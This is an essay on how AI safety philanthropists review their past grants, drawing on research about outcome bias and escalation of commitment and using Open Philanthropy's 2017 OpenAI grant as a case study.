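# How AI safety funders have reviewed their past grants, and whether they can judge themselves fairly

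## What it takes to judge an AI safety grant afterwards

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Private philanthropists pay for much of it, and a few funders decide where most of that money goes. Some of these funders have publicly reviewed old grants, asking what the money achieved and whether they were right to give it. Outsiders have asked the same questions. A retrospective is a review of this kind, done after the funder has committed the money.

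The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion across all causes and had started its AI safety work in 2015. The FTX Future Fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX for most of 2022, until the exchange went bankrupt that November. The Long-Term Future Fund, which ran from 2017 to August 2026, mostly made small grants to individuals and new projects. Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, runs a website where anyone can read the proposals and the grants. It also gives chosen individuals budgets to make grants on a funder's behalf, which is called regranting.

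AI safety funding has grown fast. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders, and its figures add up to roughly $570 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Some of that money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the total in both years. It reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in all of 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

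### Three different questions

In October 2023 Joel Becker, one of Manifund's regrantors, spent $7,200 on five weeks of Rob Long's time. Long studies whether AI systems could be conscious, and the money let him do research instead of applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of one of Anthropic's Claude models. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) counts the grant among its best.

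A reviewer could ask whether Long did the five weeks of research. That part is usually easy to check, since a grantee can provide papers, accounts or a final report.

She could also ask whether the research changed anything, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant. The difference between that and what did happen is the grant's counterfactual impact. Perhaps Long would have found the money elsewhere within a month and Eleos would exist today regardless, or perhaps he would have taken a job and never started it. Manifund considers this when judging one of its own grants, $335,000 for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It calls that success less exciting because Apollo had already received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and another funder. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, argued in its 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving* that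 if a project looks like a natural fit for another funder, paying for it probably means either funding it slightly sooner than that funder would have, or backing something that funder turned down for good reason.

Whether Becker was right to spend the money is a separate question, because it depends on what he knew in October 2023, before Eleos existed. Luck can make a good bet fail or a bad one succeed. Most people accept this in principle but still judge decisions by their results, which psychologists call outcome bias.

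The classic demonstration comes from Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). They asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3, incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, clearly correct. In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the stated odds were the same. The sample was tiny, and some students remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. But Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending, and found a larger effect (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). The effect appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

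Outcomes can still be relevant. Baron and Hershey allowed that a judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew may fairly infer something from the result, and that results can correct one's estimate of the odds in a run of similar decisions. The first exception matters a good deal for grants, because outsiders rarely see the internal documents behind them. At Open Philanthropy in 2016, staff recommended grants in internal documents, which other staff later rewrote for publication. Karnofsky said he did not expect to be able to justify every grant in writing, and feared that trying to do so would push staff towards grants that were easy to explain. Outsiders therefore have to rely on outcomes more than people with access to the internal documents, who are mostly the people who made the decision.

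### Why most failures prove little

In his essay, Karnofsky defended hits-based giving, which means accepting that most grants will fail because a few large successes should make up for the rest. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with one that had a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so a funder who cares only about the expected good should be indifferent between them. His precedents included the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped bring about the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. He conceded that survivorship bias might make such a list look too favourable, but he thought the pool of comparable philanthropists was small enough to limit the problem.

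This seems a reasonable way to choose grants, but it makes the funder's record very hard to interpret. Suppose each of a funder's grants has a 10% chance of a large success. The chance of no large success in ten grants is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%. For a funder half as good, with a 5% chance per grant, it is 60%. A reviewer who initially thought she was equally likely to be looking at either funder should, after ten straight failures, be only 63% confident that it is the weaker one. A success is not much more informative, since the better funder will have at least one large success in ten grants 65% of the time, and the weaker one 40% of the time.

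Reviewing more grants makes the judgment more reliable, but only slowly. If the reviewer looks at a hundred grants from one funder and calls the funder good when eight or more succeeded, she will wrongly mark down the better funder about one time in five and wrongly pass the weaker one about one time in eight. Some funders make this many grants. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 a year until 2024, by Manifund's count. But the calculation treats each grant's success as independent of the others. In practice, the same few people pick the grants, based on the same few views about how AI will develop, so the grants will tend to succeed or fail together.

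The calculation also assumes that everyone can recognise a hit. In a post asking donors to fund its 2026 regranting, Manifund argues that because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove the programme's value. Its main example is the $143,000 its regrantors gave in August 2023 to Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient Giving has since granted Resolution $160 million. Manifund calculates that if the early grant had been a stake in a start-up, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting in total.

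This argument has some merit, since one large enough success would make up for any number of failures. But the $7.6 million is what another funder later decided to pay, and that funder was itself betting on research not yet done. The figure is decent evidence that Manifund's regrantors spotted a promising team early, but very little evidence about whether anyone is safer.

A company that makes no profit from its customers eventually runs out of money, and investors who choose well end up with more to invest. Philanthropy has no such mechanism, so a foundation can misjudge its grants for decades and still have its endowment. Coefficient Giving listed the missing mechanism among philanthropy's basic faults when it announced its new name.

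### Why AI safety is harder than most causes

These problems affect any ambitious philanthropy, but AI safety funders must also judge grants meant to prevent a disaster that has not happened. Coefficient Giving also works on lead poisoning, where blood samples can measure progress. In Bangladesh, after a 2019 study found lead in turmeric and the food safety authority acted, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. No comparable measurement exists for the probability of an AI catastrophe. If no catastrophe occurs, the grants may have worked or the danger may never have been large, and even if one does occur, the grants may have made it less likely. Coefficient Giving says that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less informative when goals are this hard to measure, and that it relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and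 ranking grants against one another.

People also disagree about whether reaching an intermediate goal is good. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants, called this "sign uncertainty" in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (December 2020). Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might hand the lead to countries with lower safety standards. In his example, a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units in expectation, or $25,000 a unit. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, it is still twice as likely to help as to hurt, but its expected value drops to 20 units and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000. If the chance of harm rises to 40%, the expected value is zero.

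Hits-based giving can succeed even if many grants achieve nothing, as Muehlhauser pointed out, but it works much less well when grants do harm. This is a bigger problem for a retrospective than for a forecast, because two reviewers can agree on everything a grantee did and still disagree about whether to count it as a gain or a loss. In the 2023 forum thread *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, one commenter thought Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI would be a bargain if it sped up the AI race by 0.001% and made the company 5% more focused on alignment. Another thought a 0.1% speed-up would probably outweigh that gain, but was unsure enough to think the opposite could be true.

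Outsiders also cannot see some of the evidence about past grants. Julian Hazell spent two and a half years making AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), he credits funders like his former employer with a strong record of starting organisations that would not otherwise exist. But he says many of the most impressive wins he knows of are "fairly sensitive", so he can only point to a couple of familiar examples and say "trust me bro". He may well be right about the wins, but readers cannot check them or know whether there are equally sensitive failures. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, says in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that it sends reports on its private funds only to donors, which lets those funds support confidential projects. Even the list of grants can be incomplete. Manifund found that Coefficient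 Giving's public database omitted its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution. Manifund's own grants database has to rely on an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's website for that fund's grants.

### Who is left to do the reviewing

Secrecy matters more because few well-informed people have no stake in the answer. Hazell guesses that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants, and he was himself moving from one funder to another when he wrote. These people know each other and their grantees. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that it was sometimes difficult to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it. He proposed safeguards, such as telling decision-makers about connections and seeking the views of staff who had none, but held that refusing such grants would mean passing over some of the best opportunities. That position is coherent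 for someone choosing grants, but much harder to defend for someone grading them. Since August 2017, Open Philanthropy has not written publicly about its staff's personal relationships with the organisations it funds.

There has been little independent evaluation. Giving What We Can, which assesses how funds choose their grants and recommends funds to individual donors, reported in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that it had approached eight evaluators working on catastrophic risks. Only one was available and ready for assessment, and it works on nuclear weapons. An assessment can also become outdated when staff leave. To explain why the Long-Term Future Fund's managers did not simply pass on its name, Caleb Parikh wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that the fund's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. Giving What We Can accordingly decided that its earlier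 evaluation did not carry over to the successor fund, which has a new team and a somewhat different scope.

The reviewer of an AI safety grant often has an interest in the verdict, as the funder, a former employee, a grantee or a rival. The evidence is weak, which gives her a lot of freedom. If the grantee prospered, she can cite the outcome. If it failed, she can say that the bet was sound when the funder made it, and that failures are expected in hits-based giving. If it prospered but seems to have made the world more dangerous, she can dispute whether its overall effect was harmful. A hostile reviewer can use the same freedom to argue the opposite. Reviewers can do this without being dishonest, and they may not even be aware of it, as suggested by research on escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep backing or defending a failing choice because one made it.

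## What research shows about people reviewing their own decisions

Research on escalation of commitment began with a role-playing exercise. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to imagine running the finances of a company with falling profits. The company could put an extra $10 million into its consumer products division or its industrial products division. Half the students made this choice themselves and wrote a short justification, while the other half read that someone else had made it. The students then saw five years of invented results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money while the other one recovered. Finally, they split another $20 million between the two divisions.

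Students who had chosen a division and watched it fail gave it an average of about $13 million, compared with between $8 million and $9.5 million in the other three groups. The first $10 million was a sunk cost, which the company had spent and could not get back, so it should not have mattered who made the first choice. Staw thought the students were defending their earlier choice by giving the division another chance to succeed.

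If people generally behave this way, it is a problem for grant reviews, because a grant investigator (the staff member who examines a proposed grant and recommends it) also makes a choice, writes down her reasons and later sees how it went. But other researchers have had trouble replicating Staw's result.

### A famous experiment that replicates poorly

In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) gave Staw's scenario, translated into Polish, to 425 people and dropped 60 who had finished suspiciously quickly or slowly. The rest put more money into a division that had done well than into one that had done badly. Whether they had picked the division themselves made no detectable difference (p = 0.83), even when the division had done badly (p = 0.70 for the interaction).

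The sample was 50% larger than Staw's, which gave the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation between people who had made the first choice and people who had not. But Staw's effect appeared mostly in one of his four groups, and an effect concentrated in one group would have to be about twice as large to be detected as reliably. The researchers also left out the written justification, because they thought it mixed the effect of responsibility with the effect of thinking harder about the choice. This may matter for grants, because investigators write justifications that their colleagues read.

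Other attempts have had mixed results. Białek and colleagues list one that found escalation in simulated management decisions, one that found none in marketing, and one in which German participants escalated and Chinese participants did not. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, tested the idea with the standard methods of experimental economics. Their participants reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and when they had made the original investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw. The *Knee-deep in the big muddy* entry in FORRT's online atlas lists two replications of the 1976 experiment, one failed and one mixed. The mixed one, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), tested whether handing responsibility to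 someone else reduces escalation.

The older research gives Staw more support. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) pooled more than three decades of studies in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* and found that responsibility for the first decision was associated with escalation. But a meta-analysis inherits the faults of the studies it combines. If researchers who found no effect were less likely to publish, the pooled effect will be too large.

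Being responsible for a bad choice probably does sometimes make people stick with it, but less strongly and less predictably than in Staw's experiment. That experiment also differed slightly from a retrospective, because Staw asked students where to put new money, whereas a reviewer has to judge whether the old money was well spent.

### Self-justification and reputation

Staw's own explanation was self-justification. People who think of themselves as competent find it unpleasant to have chosen badly, so they look for reasons to believe that they didn't, even in private. Another explanation is that people are protecting their reputation. They know the choice was bad, but keep quiet because their boss, donors or peers would think less of them.

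These explanations lead to different predictions about a funder's reviews. If investigators are justifying their decisions to themselves, a confidential review will be as favorable as a published one, because they believe what they write in both. Promising not to punish anyone won't help much. The obvious remedy is to give the review to somebody who had no part in the grant.

If investigators are protecting their reputations, their confidential reviews should be more candid than their published ones, and they should be more honest when they expect the truth to come out. Having a colleague do the review instead may achieve little, because the colleague also works for the organisation whose reputation is at stake. Where readers admire candour, concern for reputation can even lead a funder to admit mistakes, though it has more to gain from admitting small ones.

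Staw's students had little reputation to lose, so the failed replications mostly count against self-justification. The best evidence on reputation comes from *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008), which studied how a large multinational bank lent to small and medium-sized businesses in Argentina. Each loan officer recommended how much to lend to a firm, managed the relationship, and rated the firm's risk every month from 1 (lowest) to 5, so a worse rating reflected badly on the officer who gave it. The bank's policy was to move each firm to a new officer after about three years, so officers could anticipate a handover. The researchers compared the officers' ratings with those that other banks gave the same firms, taken from a public credit registry.

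During the first two years, the officers' ratings became more optimistic than other banks' ratings, and less informative. By the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, after the researchers controlled for other banks' ratings. The optimism vanished in the third year, and by the end of that year the two groups' default rates differed by 28 percentage points.

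The ratings improved even for firms that ended up keeping the same officer, so the prospect of a successor seems to have been enough to improve them. The bank's computer program also rated the same firms, using their repayment history and financial statements. Its ratings showed no such pattern, which suggests that the firms had not changed.

Hertzberg and colleagues also followed the officers' careers. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed about 15% fewer firms. If she kept quiet and her successor exposed the problem, the damage to her career was two to four times as large. The successor could report bad news in her first six months without hurting her own career.

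This is hard to explain by self-justification. Officers who had convinced themselves that their borrowers were sound would still have believed it in the third year. These officers seem to have known which firms were in trouble and reported it once keeping quiet became riskier for them. The approaching handover had no effect on the ratings given by the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled.

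A secure reputation might therefore make it easier to be honest about failure, although research on managers is mixed. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) cite some earlier studies in which past success made managers more confident and more inclined to commit further to a failing project, and others in which it made them secure enough to stop.

The pressure that made the loan officers honest is weaker in philanthropy. A bad loan eventually defaults, and everyone can see it, but an AI safety grant may never visibly fail, so an investigator who exaggerates its success has less reason to fear that her successor will expose her.

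### When someone else does the judging

The World Bank's lending is a closer parallel to grantmaking. The Bank finances projects such as roads and schools, mostly through loans to governments. When a project ends, the staff responsible for it write a completion report and rate the outcome on a six-point scale. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, which answers to the board rather than to management, then reviews the report and gives its own rating. When the two ratings differ, the evaluators' rating is usually lower.

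We would expect this gap if staff flatter their own projects, but it could have other causes. The evaluators may apply the same rules more strictly, or the staff may know of benefits they failed to document. Because the evaluators work mainly from the staff's own report, they can easily mark a project down for missing evidence but would struggle to find a failure the report left out. So the gap could overstate or understate the staff's bias. The Argentine study avoids this problem because the researchers could check ratings against actual defaults.

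*Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. If executives cling to loans made on their watch, a bank should recognise its losses more readily after they leave. As expected, turnover among senior executives predicted both how much a bank set aside for loan losses and how much bad debt it wrote off. Loan losses did not predict turnover, which counts against the simple alternative that banks replaced executives because their loans had gone bad.

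This is probably the best field evidence for Staw's view, although it cannot show whether the departing executives believed in their loans or were hiding the truth about them. It also cannot show whether the newcomers were right. A new chief executive can gain by exaggerating the losses she inherits, a practice known as a "big bath". A 2023 draft of *Big baths around turnovers* explains that she can blame her predecessor for a terrible first year, then recover some of those losses in later years and look like the better manager. In the published version, Daniele, Desai and colleagues (2024) found that a change of chief executive made a big bath more likely at American companies. They suggest that a former chief executive who stays on the board may restrain her successor.

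*Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri, 2019) has a cleaner test, because chief executives of India's government-owned banks retire at 60 however well or badly the bank is doing. Across 79 such retirements, the new chief executives raised provisions for bad loans, as a share of income, by 8.5% in their first quarter. These provisions helped predict which banks would later have bad loans, so they were more than an accounting trick.

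But Sarkar and colleagues concluded that the newcomers were protecting themselves, rather than simply telling the truth, because they did not yet understand the risks they had inherited and did not want to be blamed for them. Lending fell by 7% during the year of the handover, and the drop did not come from cutting off borrowers whom the old management had been propping up. Share prices fell by 1.7% over the three days around the new chief executive's results, whereas earlier studies had found that investors welcome honesty about hidden losses.

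A new member of staff might also be too kind to a colleague's past grants because they feel bound by them. Białek and colleagues mention an experiment in which people were more likely to go on eating a bland cake if someone else had put time, effort and money into it. They found no sign of this effect in their own data, though, so such a bias in new staff is at most a possibility.

### When standing by a choice is reasonable

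It can be rational to continue with a project that has disappointed. Suppose a funder starts a project that will cost $3 million, expecting it to be worth $4 million. After spending $2 million, it learns that the finished project will be worth only $1.5 million. With hindsight, it should not have started, but it should still finish, because the remaining cost is only $1 million. An outsider might nevertheless accuse it of continuing only because of the money already spent. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) describes giving up too early on a successful investment as another common and costly error. A funder anxious to look unsentimental could easily make that error.

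The person who made the choice also tends to know most about it. Suppose an investigator gave a project an 80% chance of success and an outsider gave it 40%. Both then hear of a setback that is three times as likely if the project is failing as if it is succeeding. By Bayes' rule, the investigator should now be 57% confident and the outsider 18%. They have treated the news in the same way, yet the investigator still expects success and the outsider thinks she is in denial. He may be right, but if her 80% came from months of talking to the grantee, he should probably move towards her view.

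Staw's experiment has the same problem. Students who chose a division presumably thought it had better prospects, but many of those who read about someone else's choice would have picked the other division. The two groups therefore differed in what they believed as well as in who was responsible. In 2009 Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey proposed a new interpretation of the effect, preference-based escalation, in which people may stick with a failing choice simply because they still hold the opinion that led them to it.

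A funder that keeps investigators away from reviews of their own grants reduces bias but also loses information. It may be able to avoid this by letting them take part and judging them on how they made the decision rather than how it turned out. Itamar Simonson and Staw reported in 1992 that people were less prone to commit further to a failing course of action when they expected to answer for their decision process, and that making them answer for the outcome did not help. This approach would suit hits-based giving well.

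This finding has not held up either. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried to replicate the 1992 study in 2021, and FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* page lists the attempt as a failure. They kept as close to the original materials and procedure as they could, and when the first experiment found no effect, they ran another with stronger accountability. *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* offers one possible reason for such failures. Accountability for the process makes people look for information more even-handedly, but this takes time to have an effect, so it should help more in the later stages of a project. Grants last longer than laboratory experiments, so it may still work for them. Judging the process is worthwhile anyway, but a funder should not count on it to make investigators impartial.

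### Five signs to check in a published review

Readers of a retrospective can rarely find out what the reviewer privately believes, but they can often make the five checks below. All are imperfect, and an honest reviewer could fail several.

1. Did the funder fix the standard beforehand? If it wrote down what success would look like when it made the grant, the reviewer cannot later redefine success as whatever the grantee happened to do. A probability is better still. A funder that gave a grant a 30% chance of success has little to be embarrassed about when it fails, and so less reason to disguise the failure. Funders can still choose easy targets, and grantees sometimes have good reasons to change course.

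2. Did the reviewer make the grant? If so, she has both her self-image and her reputation to protect. A colleague has only the organisation's reputation to worry about, which may be enough. It is probably best if the investigator supplies the facts and somebody without a stake reaches the verdict. Outsiders can have a stake too.

3. Does the review name a particular grant as a failure? Any funder can say that some of its grants failed, and one that practises hits-based giving is practically boasting when it does. Naming the grant is more costly, because readers can check the verdict and work out who was responsible. Some foundations outside AI have done it. Even if only one grant in ten failed, and each failed or succeeded independently, a funder that reviewed fifty would have about a 0.5% chance of finding no failures at all. Reviewers may find it easier to admit an error of omission, which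 means failing to make a grant that they should have made, than an error of commission, which means making one that they should not have. An omission embarrasses no grantee. Sparing a grantee embarrassment is a decent reason for leaving out names, but readers cannot distinguish it from self-protection.

4. Do verdicts change when staff change? If a funder's opinion of a grant drops soon after the investigator leaves, and nothing new has come to light, she may have been shielding it. Her successor may equally be running down the past to make her own record look better. It helps to check whether the new verdict relies on facts that the old one ignored, and whether later events support it. If the verdict survives a complete change of staff, that is mildly reassuring, although the new staff still have the organisation's name to defend.

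5. Do funding decisions follow the verdict? At the Argentine bank, lending became more responsive to the officers' ratings as the ratings became more informative. If a funder calls a grant disappointing and then renews it on the same terms, perhaps it doesn't believe its own review. It might also have a good reason that concerns the future, such as a project that is now cheap to finish, but then it should be able to say so. Praise deserves the same check. When a funder describes a grantee as one of its great successes and stops supporting it, readers should want to know whether the grantee no longer needed the money or the funder was less impressed than it claimed.

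## The 2017 grant to OpenAI and the review that was promised

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, a nonprofit research laboratory that was then fifteen months old. The grant would provide $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's AI grants had totaled about $11 million in 2016, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. In 2017 they totaled roughly $40 million, including the $30 million for OpenAI, according to his *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*.

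OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied by proposing general support, which OpenAI could spend as it saw fit, and a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky.

### Why Open Philanthropy wanted the seat

Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote on a public page about the grant that general support for OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership, particularly the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee that side of OpenAI's work.

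The argument for the grant started from the possibility of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Few organisations were openly trying to build it while also advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. Open Philanthropy named OpenAI and DeepMind, and thought Vicarious might also qualify. A funder close to one of them could encourage safety research inside it, and researchers elsewhere might take the subject more seriously as a result. Open Philanthropy also expected to learn how the field worked, which would help it react to events that nobody could predict ten years ahead.

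Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He would argue for high-quality basic research, close analysis of future policy problems, and alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

A reviewer would therefore need to find out what changed because Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board, which is hard because directors do most of their work in private. OpenAI's later success does not vindicate the grant, because Open Philanthropy did not give the money mainly to make OpenAI succeed. Good safety research at OpenAI counts in the grant's favor only if the partnership contributed to it.

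Open Philanthropy defended the size of the grant as hits-based giving. It did not publish an estimate of the chance of success, so outsiders cannot tell how much a failure should count against the decision.

### The standard it set

Open Philanthropy listed three questions for follow-up:

1. Has the partnership led to concrete differences in what OpenAI does, or to changes in Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
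2. Does OpenAI still seem to be one of the few leading AI research groups, in its talent and its likelihood of making progress towards transformative AI?
3. How closely does Open Philanthropy agree with OpenAI's leaders on the key issues about AI risk?

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a more in-depth one at the end of the three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

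Few funders write down in advance how they will judge a grant, and Open Philanthropy deserves credit for doing so. But the standard was loose. It did not define a concrete difference or attach a probability to any of the outcomes. Because of the "and/or", OpenAI could have met it by doing excellent safety work while ignoring Karnofsky, even though the case for the grant depended on the partnership. It could also have met the standard while making the world more dangerous, as long as Karnofsky was steadily reducing the danger.

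A more serious gap is that none of the three questions covers the grant's effects. Even if the $30 million helped OpenAI build powerful systems sooner, and that was harmful, a reviewer could still answer all three favourably. A reviewer could raise this concern under the renewal test, since a company that increases the danger is hardly a positive force, but the test does not require anyone to check for it.

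### Advisers, housemates and a fiancée

The grant page ends with a short section on relationships. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Open Philanthropy wrote that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates largely on the views of its technical advisers. At least two of its advisers worked for OpenAI, though it did not say which advisers' views it had relied on, and it also talked to other AI laboratories and safety organisations. It counted its staff's informal relationships with people at OpenAI as an advantage, because they would make communication easier.

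Karnofsky's general defence of such ties is partly convincing here, since not many people in 2017 understood both machine learning and the case for worrying about it. A later review would have been more awkward. For example, Karnofsky would have had to assess the employers of his housemates and future brother-in-law to answer the question about OpenAI's leaders.

OpenAI staff reviewed the page before Open Philanthropy published it. Nobody has said whether they asked for changes, but the published page still describes at least one past disagreement. OpenAI had emphasised at its launch that it wanted to distribute AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought it might be more important to keep some breakthroughs secret. Open Philanthropy added that OpenAI's recent writing had moved closer to this view and that it no longer knew of any clear disagreements.

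Readers know about the house and the engagement only because Open Philanthropy disclosed them. Under the policy it adopted that August, it probably would not have disclosed them.

### What happened to the seat

Karnofsky's share of the board rose and then fell. OpenAI's tax filing for the end of 2017 lists six directors, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. In February 2018 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, left the board. OpenAI said this would avoid a future conflict with Tesla's work on AI, and named the remaining directors as Karnofsky, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Karnofsky was then one of four directors, and the only one from outside OpenAI, but a year later he was one of eight.

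On 11 March 2019, two years into the grant, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm called OpenAI LP. It said it needed to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff, and could not raise enough as a nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board would control the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

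Karnofsky was a director at the time, so he may have helped shape these safeguards or accepted a change he disliked. OpenAI did not report how its directors voted. The organisation that Open Philanthropy had funded was now the parent of a company that had outside investors and employed most of the staff.

The three years of funding ended in 2020, and Open Philanthropy does not appear to have renewed the grant, but Karnofsky stayed on the board for more than another year. Open Philanthropy had not said how long the arrangement for the seat would last, and people later disagreed about who the seat belonged to. Loeber thought the arrangement looked permanent. One of his readers replied that it had covered only three years, so Karnofsky could perhaps nominate a successor but not impose one.

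In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, a competitor. Karnofsky, who had by then married Daniela, left OpenAI's board that autumn, citing a potential conflict of interest. OpenAI did not announce his departure, and the exact date is unknown, but Loeber found that Karnofsky's name disappeared from the list of directors on OpenAI's website between October and November.

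Helen Toner had joined the board on 8 September. She had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy alongside Karnofsky, and was now director of strategy at a Georgetown University think tank whose launch Open Philanthropy had funded. OpenAI (2021) mentioned her old job in its announcement, but not Karnofsky or his seat. According to Wikipedia's *Helen Toner*, Karnofsky had invited her to replace him. She was probably his choice, but she no longer worked for Open Philanthropy, and there is no public evidence that she answered to it.

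On 17 November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Employees threatened to leave en masse, and he soon returned under a new board that kept only one of the four, Adam D'Angelo. When she resigned later that month, Toner (2023) wrote that the dismissal had been about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. In an interview the following May, she said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it, and that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

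News broke in September 2024 that Altman planned to remove the nonprofit board's control of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. In a letter to employees quoted by Fortune (2025), Altman said the board had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit public benefit corporation and holds a large stake in it.

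### The review that never appeared

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published either the yearly reviews or the in-depth one. It had largely given up on such reviews by March 2018, a year into the grant. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, explained that the funder had once assumed it would review each grant in depth and publish the results, but had since found that tracking individual grants taught it little, given its hits-based approach. It planned instead to hold informal calls with grantees about every six months and keep internal notes.

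Open Philanthropy changed this policy for all its grants a year before OpenAI set up its for-profit arm and more than three years before Karnofsky left the board, so it is unlikely to have made the change to hide what came later.

But Davis's argument is a poor fit for the OpenAI grant, which equaled three quarters of a year's spending on AI and gave Open Philanthropy's chief a seat on OpenAI's board. No other AI grant offered Open Philanthropy as much to learn from or put it in such a good position to observe the grantee. Davis also said that Open Philanthropy would prioritize publishing unusually clear or large lessons. If it learned none from the largest AI grant of its early years, that would itself have been worth reporting.

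Another weakness of the new process was that the review Davis described was to happen when staff renewed a grant. They would answer the questions from the original investigation, score their own predictions and decide whether to change strategy. Open Philanthropy apparently never renewed the OpenAI grant, so staff may never have reviewed it this way.

Open Philanthropy staff had finished an internal review of the AI grants by early 2018, and Karnofsky wrote that he might publish a summary. The OpenAI grant was less than a year old then, so this cannot have been the promised end-of-term review. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky reported similar internal reviews of criminal justice and farm animal welfare, still without public summaries, and announced plans for a team that could assess such reviews with some independence. A year later, Open Philanthropy had finished one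 major case study. Karnofsky explained in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that it kept its evaluations internal, in many cases because they drew on frank conversations with grantees.

Open Philanthropy put its evaluation work on hold in 2020, the year the OpenAI grant ended. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* attributes the pause to staff changes and a shift towards finding new causes, and does not mention OpenAI. Karnofsky and Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* does not mention OpenAI either, although it covers the year Karnofsky gave up his seat on OpenAI's board. It does report that Open Philanthropy reviewed its grants for land use reform and commissioned outsiders to check the analysis, which shows that it could carry out a serious retrospective, at least where it could estimate the value of an extra home. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and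 Plans For 2023*, written after the release of ChatGPT, also leaves out the OpenAI grant.

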